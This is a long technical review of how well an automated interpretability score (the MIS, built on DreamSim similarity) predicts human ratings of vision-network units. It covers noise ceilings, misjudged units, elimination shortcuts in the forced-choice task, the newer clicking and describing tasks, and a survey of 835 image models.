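For example, if the average score is 0.80 and the measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, their variance is 0.0225. The standard deviation comes from a pilot study in which Zimmermann, Klein and other members of their lab rated units from GoogLeNet and a robust ResNet-50. About 0.0047 of the variance is sampling variance, which leaves 0.0178 for real differences between units. The ceiling is therefore √(0.0178 / 0.0225), or 0.89.

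A tempting shortcut gives a higher number. It treats each unit's measured score as its true score, simulates 30 new answers from it, and correlates the simulated scores with the measured ones. But the measured scores already vary more than the true ones, because they contain one round of sampling error. The shortcut counts that error as real variation between units, so it overstates what a predictor could achieve. The mistake matters most when units differ little:

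| Standard deviation of measured scores | Correct ceiling | Ceiling with measured scores treated as true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The calculation behind the published 0.82 is unclear. According to the appendix, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel simulated human answers whose average equals a unit's HIS, computed the correlation between the MIS and the simulated HIS, and repeated this 1,000 times. Taken literally, this procedure can't give 0.82, because simulating from the measured scores adds a second round of error, which on average can only weaken the MIS's correlation of 0.80. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.15, the correlation would fall to about 0.73.

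The shortcut would give 0.82 if the measured scores had a standard deviation of about 0.10. The correct ceiling would then be only 0.69, well below the correlation that the MIS achieved. Another possibility is that the simulation generated answers from the MIS itself, treating it as each unit's true probability. The result would then be the correlation expected from a flawless MIS, and it would depend on the spread of the MIS rather than the spread of people's scores.

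The choice of ceiling affects how much a better proxy could improve on the MIS. Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling estimates the MIS's correlation with people's true scores. A ceiling of 0.82 gives an estimate of 0.98, which leaves hardly any room to improve. A ceiling of 0.89 gives 0.90, which leaves about a fifth of the real variation between units unexplained. Until someone recalculates the ceiling, the claim that the MIS is nearly perfect is not well supported.

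The public IMI data could be used to estimate the ceiling on how well an automated score can correlate with the human scores. One could randomly split each unit's answers into two halves, compute a score from each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. If that correlation is r, the reliability of the full scores is 2r / (1 + r), and the ceiling is the square root of that reliability. Anyone reporting the result should state which release they used, since version 1.0 of *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* lists just over 69,000 answers that passed the quality checks, while the paper reports 76,000.

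The ceiling also depends on how the answers are split in half, because some of a unit's ten tasks are easier than others. Splitting the answers within each task counts only disagreement between raters as noise, which suits a proxy given exactly the same tasks as the raters. Putting five tasks in each half also counts the choice of photographs as noise. This gives a lower ceiling and suits a proxy given different tasks for the same unit.

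More answers would raise the ceiling. With 100 per unit instead of 30, it would go from 0.89 to about 0.96 in the example.

### Agreement in value

A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the two scores have similar values. If the MIS were always 0.1 too high, both correlations would be 1. That offset wouldn't affect the ranking of units, but it would matter to someone who calls every unit below 0.6 uninterpretable, because some units that belong below the cutoff would score above it.

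The choice of α already builds in some agreement between the values of the automated and human scores, so the test on new units provides better evidence. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel report that people's scores for the easiest and hardest groups were close to the predicted averages. This match is closer than one might expect, because units picked for extreme scores on an imperfect measure usually score less extremely on another.

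The MIS and HIS can still differ noticeably for individual units. If both scores have the same average, a standard deviation of 0.15 and a correlation of 0.80, a unit's MIS typically differs from its measured HIS by about 9.5 percentage points. Much of this difference comes from sampling error among the raters. Once that error is removed, the MIS differs from the true human score by about 6.5 points, roughly the error of a score based on 30 people's answers.

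On those assumptions, computing the MIS for a unit is about as accurate as using 30 human raters. Collecting more answers from raters reduces their error, but recomputing the MIS doesn't make it more accurate.

### Independent checks

The team that designed the MIS produced all of the correlations above, most of them from a single set of human answers. Colin and colleagues came closest to an outside check in 2026, when they recruited new people to do the forced-choice task on units from two IMI models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They were testing whether people can succeed without informative positive images, so they did not compare the answers with the MIS. They mention its correlation with human results only as earlier work. Their main experiments used different tasks, so they aren't a direct replication either.

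A replication could be small. Collecting 30 answers for each of 300 randomly chosen units from models outside IMI would take 9,000 trials, or 225 people doing 40 trials each. At the IMI rate of $2.79 per person, that would cost about $630 before platform fees and rejected responses. If the correlation were again 0.80, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.76 to 0.84.

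## Which units does the score misjudge?

The MIS is too high for some units and too low for others. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel published eight examples without a systematic analysis of the errors, so most explanations have to be inferred from how the program compares images.

### Eight published errors

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel chose four units that people found harder than the MIS predicted and four that they found easier:

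| Model | Position in the network | Unit | MIS compared with the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Fourth block | 573 | Too high |
| DenseNet-201 | Block 3, layer 10, normalization | 138 | Too high |
| DenseNet-201 | Block 3, layer 29, convolution | 39 | Too high |
| DenseNet-201 | Block 3, layer 35, normalization | 123 | Too high |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Stage 4, convolution | 430 | Too low |
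| DenseNet-201 | Block 3, layer 48, convolution | 21 | Too low |
| DenseNet-201 | Block 3, layer 48, normalization | 1369 | Too low |
| ViT-B/32 | First block, normalization | 358 | Too low |

They print the 20 most and 20 least activating photographs for each unit, but they don't discuss how they picked the units or what the photographs have in common.

Five of the eight examples come from DenseNet-201, although IMI covers nine models. If the examples were a random sample of the largest errors, the chance of so many coming from any one model would be less than 1%. But without a stated selection rule, the cluster could just reflect which units the team found worth showing. The DenseNet errors go in both directions, so raising or lowering all of that network's scores would not fix them. The errors for the two CLIP units also go in both directions, so they give no sign that DreamSim inflates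 the scores of CLIP models because it shares their kind of training.

Sampling error in the human scores probably explains part of the gaps. Suppose every IMI unit had a true rate of 80% and the MIS predicted exactly that. About eight of the 767 measured scores would still be off by 20 percentage points or more, because each comes from only 30 answers. Anyone who looks for the largest gaps will find many such units.

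New answers would separate bad luck from real errors. Twenty people doing the standard 40 trials each would give 100 answers for each of the eight units and cost about $56 before fees. The individual answers that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel released could also show whether the mistakes on an overrated unit come from one confusing task or from all ten.

### Details and rules that DreamSim can miss

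The explanations that follow are inferences from the method, not findings about the eight units.

DreamSim compares whole images, so it can miss a small pattern that otherwise different scenes share. Suppose a unit responds to small round spots, and its top photographs show a domino, a ladybug and a colander. A person may notice the spots and choose correctly every time, but DreamSim may rate the photographs as hardly more alike than any others. If the margin is only 0.04, the predicted probability of a correct choice is 0.56, and the MIS rates an easy unit as almost impossible.

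*DiffSim* (2024) makes a related criticism of CLIP and DINO, two of the networks inside DreamSim. Each compresses an image into a single list of 768 numbers, which emphasizes an object's category over the details of its appearance. The length of the list is probably not the main problem, because when Fu and colleagues cut DreamSim's combined list from 1,792 numbers to 512, its agreement with people on their triplets fell only from 96.2% to 95.7%. But those triplets rarely depend on one small detail, so the test can't rule out that the list loses such details at any length.

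Fine structure and direction may cause similar errors. Among image pairs on which similarity models disagreed, Fu and colleagues found that DreamSim rated two honeycombs as close despite their different cell widths, while DISTS separated them. In another test, flipping an image from left to right had little effect on DreamSim's choices. Such a flip reverses the slant of lines, so if a unit's positive images contain one slant and its negative images the other, DreamSim may rate the two sets as similar even though a person could spot the difference.

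People can also find a rule that has little to do with appearance, such as "things that hold water". DreamSim is likely to be weak on such rules because of how Fu and colleagues tuned it. They checked their networks against THINGS, a dataset of 4.7 million human choices about which of three objects is the odd one out. Tuning made the networks agree less with those choices, probably because it rewards attention to pose, color and layout within a single category.

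*Towards Unified Benchmark and Models for Multi-Modal Perceptual Metrics* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader version of this problem. Models tuned for one kind of similarity judgment, including DreamSim, generalized poorly to other kinds and could do worse than plain CLIP. Some of the paper's tasks, such as rating captions, have no bearing on the MIS. A more relevant task is finding the odd one out among three ImageNet photographs, two of which belong to the same broad group of categories. The weakness across the whole benchmark is a reason to test DreamSim on that task, but doesn't establish that DreamSim fails at it.

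Three of the four underrated examples come from fairly late layers, where units tend to respond to more complex things, so abstract rules would be a natural explanation. The fourth comes from the first block of a vision transformer, where an abstract rule is unlikely and a fine pattern is a better guess.

The program may also choose correctly when people can't, because it averages 18 comparisons for each query. This lets it pick up a faint tendency that no single pair of images makes obvious, such as slightly more cluttered scenes. If each query is on average 0.1 more similar to its own set than to the opposite one, the margin is 0.2 and the probability of a correct choice is 0.78. People looking for something they can recognize might do no better than chance. This could explain some of the overrated units.

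### Units with several themes

A polysemantic unit can score well as long as all its themes differ from the negative images. Suppose a unit responds to dogs and to cars, and a task shows five dogs and four cars as positive images. Any two dog photographs have a similarity of 0.6, as do any two car photographs. Every other pair, including pairs of negative images, has a similarity of 0.1.

If the strongly activating query is a dog, its average similarity to the positive images is

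(5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.1) / 9 ≈ 0.38

The dog query has a similarity of 0.38 to the positive images and 0.1 to the negative images, a difference of 0.28. The other query has a similarity of 0.1 to both sets, so its difference is zero. The margin between the two queries is therefore 0.28, which gives a probability of 0.85. If the first query is a car instead of a dog, the probability is 0.80. A unit with equal numbers of dog and car queries would score about 0.83, which is within the range of average scores for whole models.

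The same calculation works for other numbers of themes. The last column assumes that the negative images resemble each other somewhat, with a similarity of 0.3 instead of 0.1:

| Themes among the nine positive images | MIS, unrelated negative images | MIS, similar negative images |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Two (five images and four) | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Three (three images each) | 0.74 | 0.91 |
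| Nine (one image each) | 0.59 | 0.83 |

The MIS falls as themes are added, so it penalizes mixed units to some extent. The drop is much smaller when the negative images are alike, because the program can then choose by elimination. With similar negative images, a unit with nine unrelated themes scores as well as the two-theme unit does with unrelated ones.

A unit with a single loose theme can get the same score as the dog-and-car unit. If all its strongly activating photographs have a similarity of 0.35 to each other, the margin is 0.25 and the MIS is again 0.83. The program can't distinguish the two cases because it compares each query with the average of the positive images.

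People would probably find the dog-and-car unit easy, since a new dog clearly belongs with the five dogs on the screen, and they might well score higher than 0.83. The MIS would then underestimate the human score, even though it is high for a unit with two unrelated meanings. A high score from either people or the program is therefore weak evidence that a unit has only one theme.

### Which of DreamSim's weaknesses affect real photographs?

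Much of the evidence about DreamSim comes from generated or edited images, but the MIS normally compares unedited ImageNet photographs, where some of DreamSim's apparent weaknesses matter less.

DreamSim, for example, favors foreground objects, which Fu and colleagues found by replacing parts of generated images with random noise. They also measured how often DreamSim picks the same image as a simple comparison of colors, where 50% is chance. On the generated triplets, it agreed with foreground color 71.7% of the time and with background color 65.4%. On triplets of photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, the figures were 58.3% and 58.7%.

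The categories in the COCO photographs give a similar result. DreamSim's choices matched similarity in objects 58.7% of the time and similarity in surroundings such as grass and sky 59.5% of the time. DreamSim gives objects more weight than LPIPS and DISTS do, but it doesn't ignore backgrounds. The MIS may therefore be more accurate for units that respond to sky or grass than the noise experiment suggests.

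DreamSim was also sensitive to color in the COCO photographs, where its choices agreed with overall color 58.4% of the time, compared with 54.1% for OpenCLIP and 65.3% for LPIPS. But when Fu and colleagues inspected pairs of these photographs, DreamSim seemed to weigh shared content more heavily than appearance. A unit that responds to one color across many kinds of objects could therefore get too low a score.

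Misjudged textures are less of a concern when the texture fills the image. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared pairs of crops from the same original texture with pairs of one original and one generated crop. Of DreamSim, LPIPS and DISTS, DreamSim most consistently rated the two original crops as more similar than the mixed pairs. The test doesn't cover ImageNet photographs in which the relevant texture appears only on a small area, such as a sleeve or a lampshade.

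The score may also be less reliable for photographs of people. Fu and colleagues left out prompts such as "man" and "baby" because the image generator often produced malformed people, and faces appear in less than 0.5% of their dataset. They describe images of people as outside the model's domain. DreamSim still responds to whether a photograph contains a person, but its training data had few examples of which differences between people matter to human viewers. Scores for units that respond to faces, hands or hairstyles therefore deserve extra caution.

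There is also some evidence that DreamSim works on real photographs, even though it was trained on generated images. Fu and colleagues used five similarity models to search the COCO photographs for images like a given one, and asked people which result was most similar. People preferred DreamSim's result 33.6% of the time, ahead of DINO's at 28.1%.

DreamSim fails most dramatically on images altered to mislead it, but this weakness has little effect on ordinary scores. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) made tiny changes of this kind to the reference image of each triplet. DreamSim's agreement with people fell from 96% to 46%, and slightly larger changes reduced it to about 1%. In a separate attack on 500 ImageNet photographs, the average DreamSim distance between a photograph and its nearly identical altered copy rose to about 0.6.

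Ordinary photographs don't contain changes of this kind, so the attacks don't undermine scores from natural exemplars. Feature visualizations are more like the attacks because they are also made by an optimizer. But that optimizer is set up to activate the unit under study, not to mislead DreamSim, so any effect on the score would be accidental.

### How to find doubtful units

Several checks need little computation once the program has stored the DreamSim embeddings. They can narrow thousands of units down to a few worth looking at, but they can't prove that a score is wrong.

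A unit is worth checking if it ranks high with DreamSim but low with another similarity model. Ranks are safer to compare than raw scores because each model has its own scale. For the IMI units, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel provide interactive plots of the human scores against the MIS from DreamSim, LPIPS and DISTS.

DISTS is a reasonable second check because it uses a different kind of network and still predicts the human scores fairly well. CLIP is probably less useful because DreamSim contains a version of it. In *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark of generated story illustrations, DreamSim distance and CLIP similarity correlated at −0.98 across 32 system configurations. That correlation is between averages, but it suggests that the two models often make the same mistakes.

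For units from CLIP models, a tuned version of DINO alone would be a better check than DreamSim. DINO was not trained on captions, and after the same tuning it matched human judgments on 94.6% of triplets in Fu and colleagues' test, almost as often as DreamSim. If a CLIP unit scores much lower with DINO than with DreamSim, the shared training with captions may have inflated its MIS.

Checking the spread across the 20 tasks shows whether the program does equally well in every task, which the average hides. Suppose the dog-and-car unit has seven dogs and two cars among its positive images. With unrelated negative images, the probability of a correct choice is 0.92 when the query is a dog but only 0.67 when it is a car, so the query images in the low-scoring tasks reveal the second theme. With five dogs and four cars, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.80, so this check would probably miss an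 even mix.

Clustering the positive images works better for even mixes. The 200 most activating photographs form 19,900 pairs, and the similarities between paired photographs show whether the set falls into groups. The dog-and-car unit and the unit with one loose theme have the same MIS, but the similarities would split into values near 0.6 and near 0.1 for the dog-and-car unit, while they would all be near 0.35 for the other.

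*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses embeddings of a unit's example images to measure how clear their common theme is and whether they contain several distinct meanings. It compares these measures with people's judgments in user studies.

Someone still has to look at the photographs, because clustering can also suggest two themes when the unit responds to a single feature. Ladybugs and dominoes would form separate clusters even if the unit responds to the spots in both. And if DreamSim's embeddings don't capture a difference between two themes, clustering those embeddings won't reveal it.

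Asking people about a sample of units is the only direct way to check the human score. Collecting 30 answers for each of 100 units would take 75 people and cost about $210 before fees. That would usually be enough to catch errors of 20 percentage points or more, but checking a suspected error of 10 points would take about 100 answers per unit.

The sample should include some randomly chosen units as well as those the other checks flagged. Testing only flagged units would show how often a flag is right, but not how many bad scores the checks missed.

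## Does the task measure understanding of the unit?

A proxy can predict human choices perfectly and still mislead if people can make those choices without understanding the unit. In the forced-choice task, a rater can succeed by eliminating the query that fits the weakly activating images. Colin and colleagues measured how often this works, then designed two tests without those images.

### Removing the useful positive images

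Colin and colleagues ran a control experiment on two of the IMI models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They kept the trial format but replaced the positive explanation images with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation ranking, 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs show little or nothing about what activates the unit, so people who rely on the positive images should be right half the time.

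People did better than that. For ResNet-50, 62 participants chose correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 participants chose correctly in 53.6% of 1,840 trials (51.3% to 55.9%). In the paper's example trial, a rater can easily tell from the negative images that the unit does not detect corn, but would struggle to say what the positive images have in common.

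The intervals treat all trials as independent, although each person answered 40 of them and some units are easier than others. Correct intervals would probably be wider, which matters most for ViT-B/32 because its result is close to 50%.

Middling photographs can also influence how raters answer. Raters may find a false theme in them and pick the wrong query, which would make elimination look weaker than it is. Raters who notice that the positive images are useless may instead study the negative ones harder than they would in an ordinary trial. The 60.0% therefore shows that elimination can work, but it doesn't measure how many correct answers in the original experiment depended on it.

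### Does the model ranking reverse?

In the original experiment, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's baseline and conclude that the ranking reverses, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 27 (26.4 from the rounded figures).

Subtraction puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, since a model with a higher baseline has less room to improve. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline, while ViT-B/32 could gain 46.4. Dividing each gain by the available room gives nearly identical results:

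| Model | Original score | Control score | Difference | Share of available room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23.0 points | 57.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26.4 points | 56.9% |

A simple model of the rater explains the last column. Suppose elimination works in a share *e* of trials, the positive images give away the answer in a share *k*, the two are independent, and the rater guesses when neither works. Accuracy is then

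1 − (1 − e)(1 − k) / 2

In the control, k is zero, so the baselines imply that elimination works in 20% of trials for ResNet-50 and 7% for ViT-B/32. The original scores then give k values of 0.575 and 0.569, respectively. The positive images are therefore about equally helpful for both models, but elimination works more often for ResNet-50. Subtracting the baseline from ResNet-50's score removes the trials in which the positive images and elimination would both have worked.

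The data are also too noisy to support a ranking in either direction. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across units, as in the pilot study for IMI, the average over 84 units has a standard error of about 1.6 points. With the error in the two baselines included, the 3.4-point gap between the models' gains has a standard error of nearly 3 points. ResNet-50's original 3-point lead was no more reliable. The subtraction also combines control answers from new participants with scores from other people three years earlier.

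The control provides good evidence that the baselines differ, because their confidence intervals do not overlap. A small difference in raw scores between two models may therefore come from their weakly activating images.

### Shortcut or evidence?

Whether elimination counts as a flaw depends on the explanation's purpose. If the purpose is to name the pattern that activates a unit, knowing that the pattern isn't corn helps little. But if the purpose is to predict the unit's activation, the images that lower it are as relevant as those that raise it.

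Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel take the second view, listing elimination as one of two ways to solve the task. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel gave raters no strategy, to avoid biasing the results. Earlier, Borowski and colleagues had found that people tended to do better when they saw negative images as well as positive ones. In conversations after that experiment, three participants emphasized that the negative images were important to their decisions.

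Neuroscience offers some support for treating weak responses as informative. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes many neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys that have a raised resting activity, which one kind of feature increases and a different kind suppresses. The study therefore searches 1.2 million ImageNet photographs for the ones that most and least activate each neuron, as predicted by a computer model. It calls looking at both the most and the least activating images essential for neurons that respond to most images to some degree.

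The comparison works only for units that can be suppressed. Many networks pass activations through a rectifier, which replaces every negative value with zero. If a unit outputs zero for thousands of photographs, its nine "least activating" images are an arbitrary selection from them. A theme among those images would be a coincidence and would not describe the unit.

The choice of baseline depends on the same distinction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, defines an explanation's usefulness as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without any explanation. The negative images are part of the explanation, so by this definition the baseline should show only the queries. Borowski and colleagues found that people who saw only the queries scored close to chance for GoogLeNet. If the same is true of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, subtracting the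 baseline does not change their order.

A sensible solution is to report two scores. The usual score would measure how well people predict extreme activations from everything they see, and a second score would measure how much the positive images contribute.

### Running the control on the MIS

The control is easy to run on the MIS, because the program's margin splits exactly into a part that depends on the positive images and a part that depends on the negative ones. Let μ₀ be the average DreamSim embedding of nine photographs from the middle of the unit's range. Adding and subtracting μ₀ in the earlier formula gives:

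Δ₊ − Δ₋ = (z(q₊) − z(q₋)) · (μ₊ − μ₀) + (z(q₊) − z(q₋)) · (μ₀ − μ₋)

The first term is the margin in a control where middling photographs replace the negative images. The second term is the margin in the opposite control, from Colin and colleagues, where middling photographs replace the positive images. Passing each term through the sigmoid and averaging over the 20 tasks gives one score for each half of the explanation.

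Take the two invented units from earlier, the one that responds to stripes and the one whose strongly activating images have almost nothing in common. Both have sky photographs as negative images. Assume that the striped unit's queries both have a similarity of 0.26 to the middling photographs, and that the other unit's queries have a similarity of 0.2:

| Unit | Usual score | Only negative images informative | Only positive images informative |
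|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes against sky | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated images against sky | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The two units have nearly the same score on the usual MIS, but the last column separates them completely. It also avoids the dispute over whether to subtract or divide, because the two parts of the margin add together before the sigmoid caps the score.

Running this for a whole network would require 180 photographs per unit to fill 20 tasks. They would come from the middle of the unit's activation ranking, around rank 640,000 in ImageNet's training set. The program has already computed their embeddings and activations, so this would add little computation.

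Researchers can first check the program against the human control. When only the negative images are informative, the score should be higher for ResNet-50 than for ViT-B/32, as it was with people. If it is, the program could estimate a baseline for each of the 835 models in the MIS survey. Researchers should also report the share of correct choices, because the sigmoid's constant was fitted to the usual task and may not suit the control's smaller margins.

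Neither Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel nor Colin and colleagues report running such a control on the MIS, and it appears to be untried. Klindt and colleagues used a program that ignores the negative images, so it can't use them to eliminate a query, but they did not compare it with a version that includes those images.

Research on language models has a similar problem. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes shortcuts in public data used to score explanations automatically, warns that they could inflate scores, and proposes four checks. The shortcuts are specific to text, but in both fields a high score may partly reflect how the test was built.

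### Less extreme images

The control still uses query images from the far ends of a unit's range, so a person could recognize them without knowing how the unit responds to the million photographs in between.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this with ResNet-50 and its CLIP-trained version. They kept the most extreme photographs as explanation images but took the queries from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Even the easiest condition, the 99th percentile, differs greatly from the original task, where queries come from the top 200 photographs. About 12,800 ImageNet photographs activate a unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile, and about 192,000 activate it more strongly than one at the 85th.

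Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at lower percentiles. With feature visualizations as explanations, it was already close to chance at the 99th percentile. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel left feature visualizations out of the harder conditions because people had scored fairly low with them even in the original task. They conclude that people's understanding of a unit's overall behavior is quite limited.

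Almost every unit became harder, and some units with high scores on the original task still dropped a lot. Sampling error explains some of this, because a unit that scored well partly by luck will tend to score lower when new people rate it. By mistake, only 63 of the 80 units were the same at all difficulty levels, but the average decline was similar when Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the analysis with those 63.

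The harder queries might show something different from the explanation images. A unit could respond very strongly to dogs and moderately to cars, in which case nine explanation images of dogs would not help anyone with a query that shows a car. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reply that activations form a single smooth hump with no separate peak at the extremes, so the harder queries should reflect the same kind of behavior. They show this for 15 GoogLeNet units, but the experiment used two other networks. A smooth hump is also weak evidence that the images share content, since responses to dogs and cars can overlap and form a single hump.

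People may also fail because the pattern is hard to see. A unit's activation is usually an average over the whole image, so a photograph at the 85th percentile may contain the right texture only in one small corner, where a rater who understands the unit could miss it.

Programs show a similar decline. Klindt and colleagues drew both the explanation images and the queries from progressively narrower bands around the middle of the range, down to the 45th to 55th percentile. Accuracy fell whether the program compared images by color, LPIPS similarity or category label. Directions found by clustering still did better than single neurons at every level of difficulty, so that comparison does not depend on extreme images.

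Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel recomputed the MIS for their 835 models with queries from the 2nd and 98th percentiles. Scores fell to a plotted range of about 0.4 to 0.8, compared with 0.6 to 1 for the usual task. A score below 0.5 means the program tends to favor the wrong query.

The order of the nine IMI models also partly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two orders. GoogLeNet stayed first and CLIP ResNet-50 second, while ConvNeXt-B and the two vision transformers stayed at the bottom. ResNet-50 dropped from third to sixth, behind WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and the robust ResNet-50. Rankings in the middle therefore depend on how extreme the queries are.

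Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel do not report how well the MIS predicts people's scores for single units in the harder tests. Researchers could settle this with the public answers for the two ResNets, and should do so before using the percentile version to judge particular units.

### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues replace the choice between two images with two other tasks. In the localizability task, people click on the spot in a new photograph where they think the unit activates. In the semanticity task, people write a short description of what the unit represents and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues called this second task "nameability" in an earlier abstract.

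Both tasks use the same explanation: a feature visualization, nine strongly activating photographs, and nine heatmaps showing where the unit activates in them. It includes no weakly activating images. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the unit's activation changes.

The units are directions from sparse autoencoders trained on the last layer of six vision transformers. Colin and colleagues took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and selected the three units that mattered most to a classifier's prediction for that photograph. This gives 1,677 trials and between 545 and 1,305 different units per model. The results therefore describe units that are useful for classification, whereas the units in IMI were drawn at random.

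A click earns a score according to how its spot ranks in the photograph's heatmap. If *p* is the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and *m* is the same share for the heatmap's average value, the score is

- 0.5 × p / m, if p is below m
- 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

For example, suppose the average value is at the 70th percentile (m = 0.70) and someone clicks on a spot at the 85th. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.75. Random clicks score 0.75 − 0.5m on average, which is 0.40 in this example. Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance level, but that is true only when m is 0.5. Heatmaps with a small hot spot tend to have a high m, so random clicks score lower on focused units than on diffuse ones.

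A description's plausibility is its average CLIP similarity to small crops around the unit's strongest response in each of the nine photographs. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same unit, measured with a sentence-embedding language model. Semanticity covers about 300 units per model, with around three descriptions each.

After quality checks, 13,400 responses from 377 people remained. The table gives each model's scores, with localizability on a scale of 0 to 100:

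| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S/16 | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The first two models learned from labeled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which learn from broader data for use in many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned from captioned images, and the DINO models learned from images alone. All four score below ViT-B/16, the model of the same size trained on labeled photographs, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. People are most confident about DINOv2, but it comes last on localizability and agreement, so their feeling of understanding is a poor guide here.

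The top and bottom of the ranking are more secure than the middle. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B/16 stayed first, but ViT-S/16 fell behind DINOv3 and CLIP. When they repeated the plausibility scoring with six other image-text models, the two labeled models stayed on top and SigLIP stayed last every time, even when SigLIP was used for the scoring. But CLIP fell from first to third among the four foundation models when BLIP was used.

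The MIS agrees with the new tests on one comparable pair. CLIP ViT-B/32 scores lower on the MIS than the ordinary ViT-B/32, with both extreme and less extreme queries, and people in the new tests did worse on CLIP than on ViT-B/16. The networks, layers and units differ, so the agreement is encouraging but weak evidence.

### Why focused units do well

The models with the most focused units also did best. Colin and colleagues measured locality, which is 0 for a uniform heatmap and 1 if all its activation is on a single pixel. Across the six models, locality correlated at 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. They label these as Spearman correlations, but a Spearman correlation of six untied ranks can't be 0.91 or 0.99, so they may be Pearson correlations.

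The link between locality and localizability may come partly from the measurement, since RISE heatmaps supply both the locality values and the target for the clicks. Agreement between written descriptions provides better evidence because its scoring doesn't use heatmaps. But six models are very few, and focused units may coincide with some other property that makes a model easier to understand. A second measure, based on how well the heatmaps compress, correlated significantly only with agreement between descriptions.

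In IMI, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no meaningful relation between local contrast in a unit's activation map and the unit's human score. This result and the newer study's can both be right, because IMI compares single units while the newer study compares averages for whole models. The newer study also shows people heatmaps, which help most when the activation is concentrated in one place, whereas IMI raters see only photographs.

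### Do the new tests avoid shortcuts?

Colin and colleagues argue that, with no wrong option to eliminate, people must understand a unit to do well. But someone could still click on the most prominent object in every photograph. The instructions warn that the target isn't always the main object, yet the selection favors units that help classify a photograph, and those probably respond to its main object often.

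This concern is realistic. In an experiment by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, people who had to judge which of two covered spots mattered more to a unit were right 60% of the time without seeing any explanation images. The clicking task needs a similar control, in which people see no explanation or one that belongs to another unit, but Colin and colleagues don't report one.

Elimination may also have been less of a problem for their units than for those in IMI. The sparse autoencoders keep only 38 units active per image patch, out of 7,680 in most of the models. The average unit is therefore active on about 0.5% of patches and outputs zero for many photographs. In a forced-choice task, the negative images for such a unit would be nearly random, leaving little to eliminate. Running all three tasks on the same units would show how much of the difference in results comes from the task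 and how much from the choice of units.

### What machine versions would need

A machine version of the clicking task needs a similarity model that compares parts of images. DreamSim produces one embedding for the whole image, which doesn't show where to click. A program could average the embeddings of the patches that the nine heatmaps highlight, find the most similar patch in the new photograph and "click" there. The patch embeddings should come from a different network than the one under study, because the task might be too easy with that network's own embeddings.

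The program would also need a target. RISE could supply one, but it has to run many masked copies of every image through the network, which would take a lot of computation for millions of units. Using the unit's own activation map would take much less, but researchers would have to check that it gives similar scores. They could then compare the program's clicks with human clicks on the same photographs, and with a simple rule that always picks the most prominent object.

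Descriptions are already scored automatically, but a model is still needed to write them. This model should differ from the one that judges plausibility, because two copies of the same model may make the same mistakes. Agreement is harder to automate. Several descriptions may agree because one model wrote them all, even if people would interpret the unit differently, so the descriptions should come from several separately trained models.

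Plausibility also needs a stricter test than similarity to the top photographs. If a unit responds to feathers, "bird" would fit all nine photographs and could score well. Cropping helps a little because it favors descriptions of the relevant part, but a crop of feathers still shows part of a bird. A better test would use the description to predict the unit's activation on new photographs, including featherless birds and feathers without birds.

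## What have the scores been used to find?

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used the MIS to compare 835 image models and the layers inside them, and to follow one network through its training. Higher accuracy went with lower scores, both across models and during training. It is less certain that people find more accurate models harder to understand, because the studies with human raters covered too few models to detect a relation of that size.

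### The survey of 835 models

The survey includes the nine IMI models, a second robust ResNet-50 and 825 models from timm, a widely used library of trained image models. All were trained at least partly on ImageNet. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel scored every non-constant unit outside each model's first and last layers, more than 70 million in total.

The average MIS of a model ranges from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet ranks first with 0.908, only slightly ahead of a ResNet-34 with 0.904. Its top rank fits its reputation among researchers as unusually understandable and agrees with the 2023 human study, in which none of the newer models did better.

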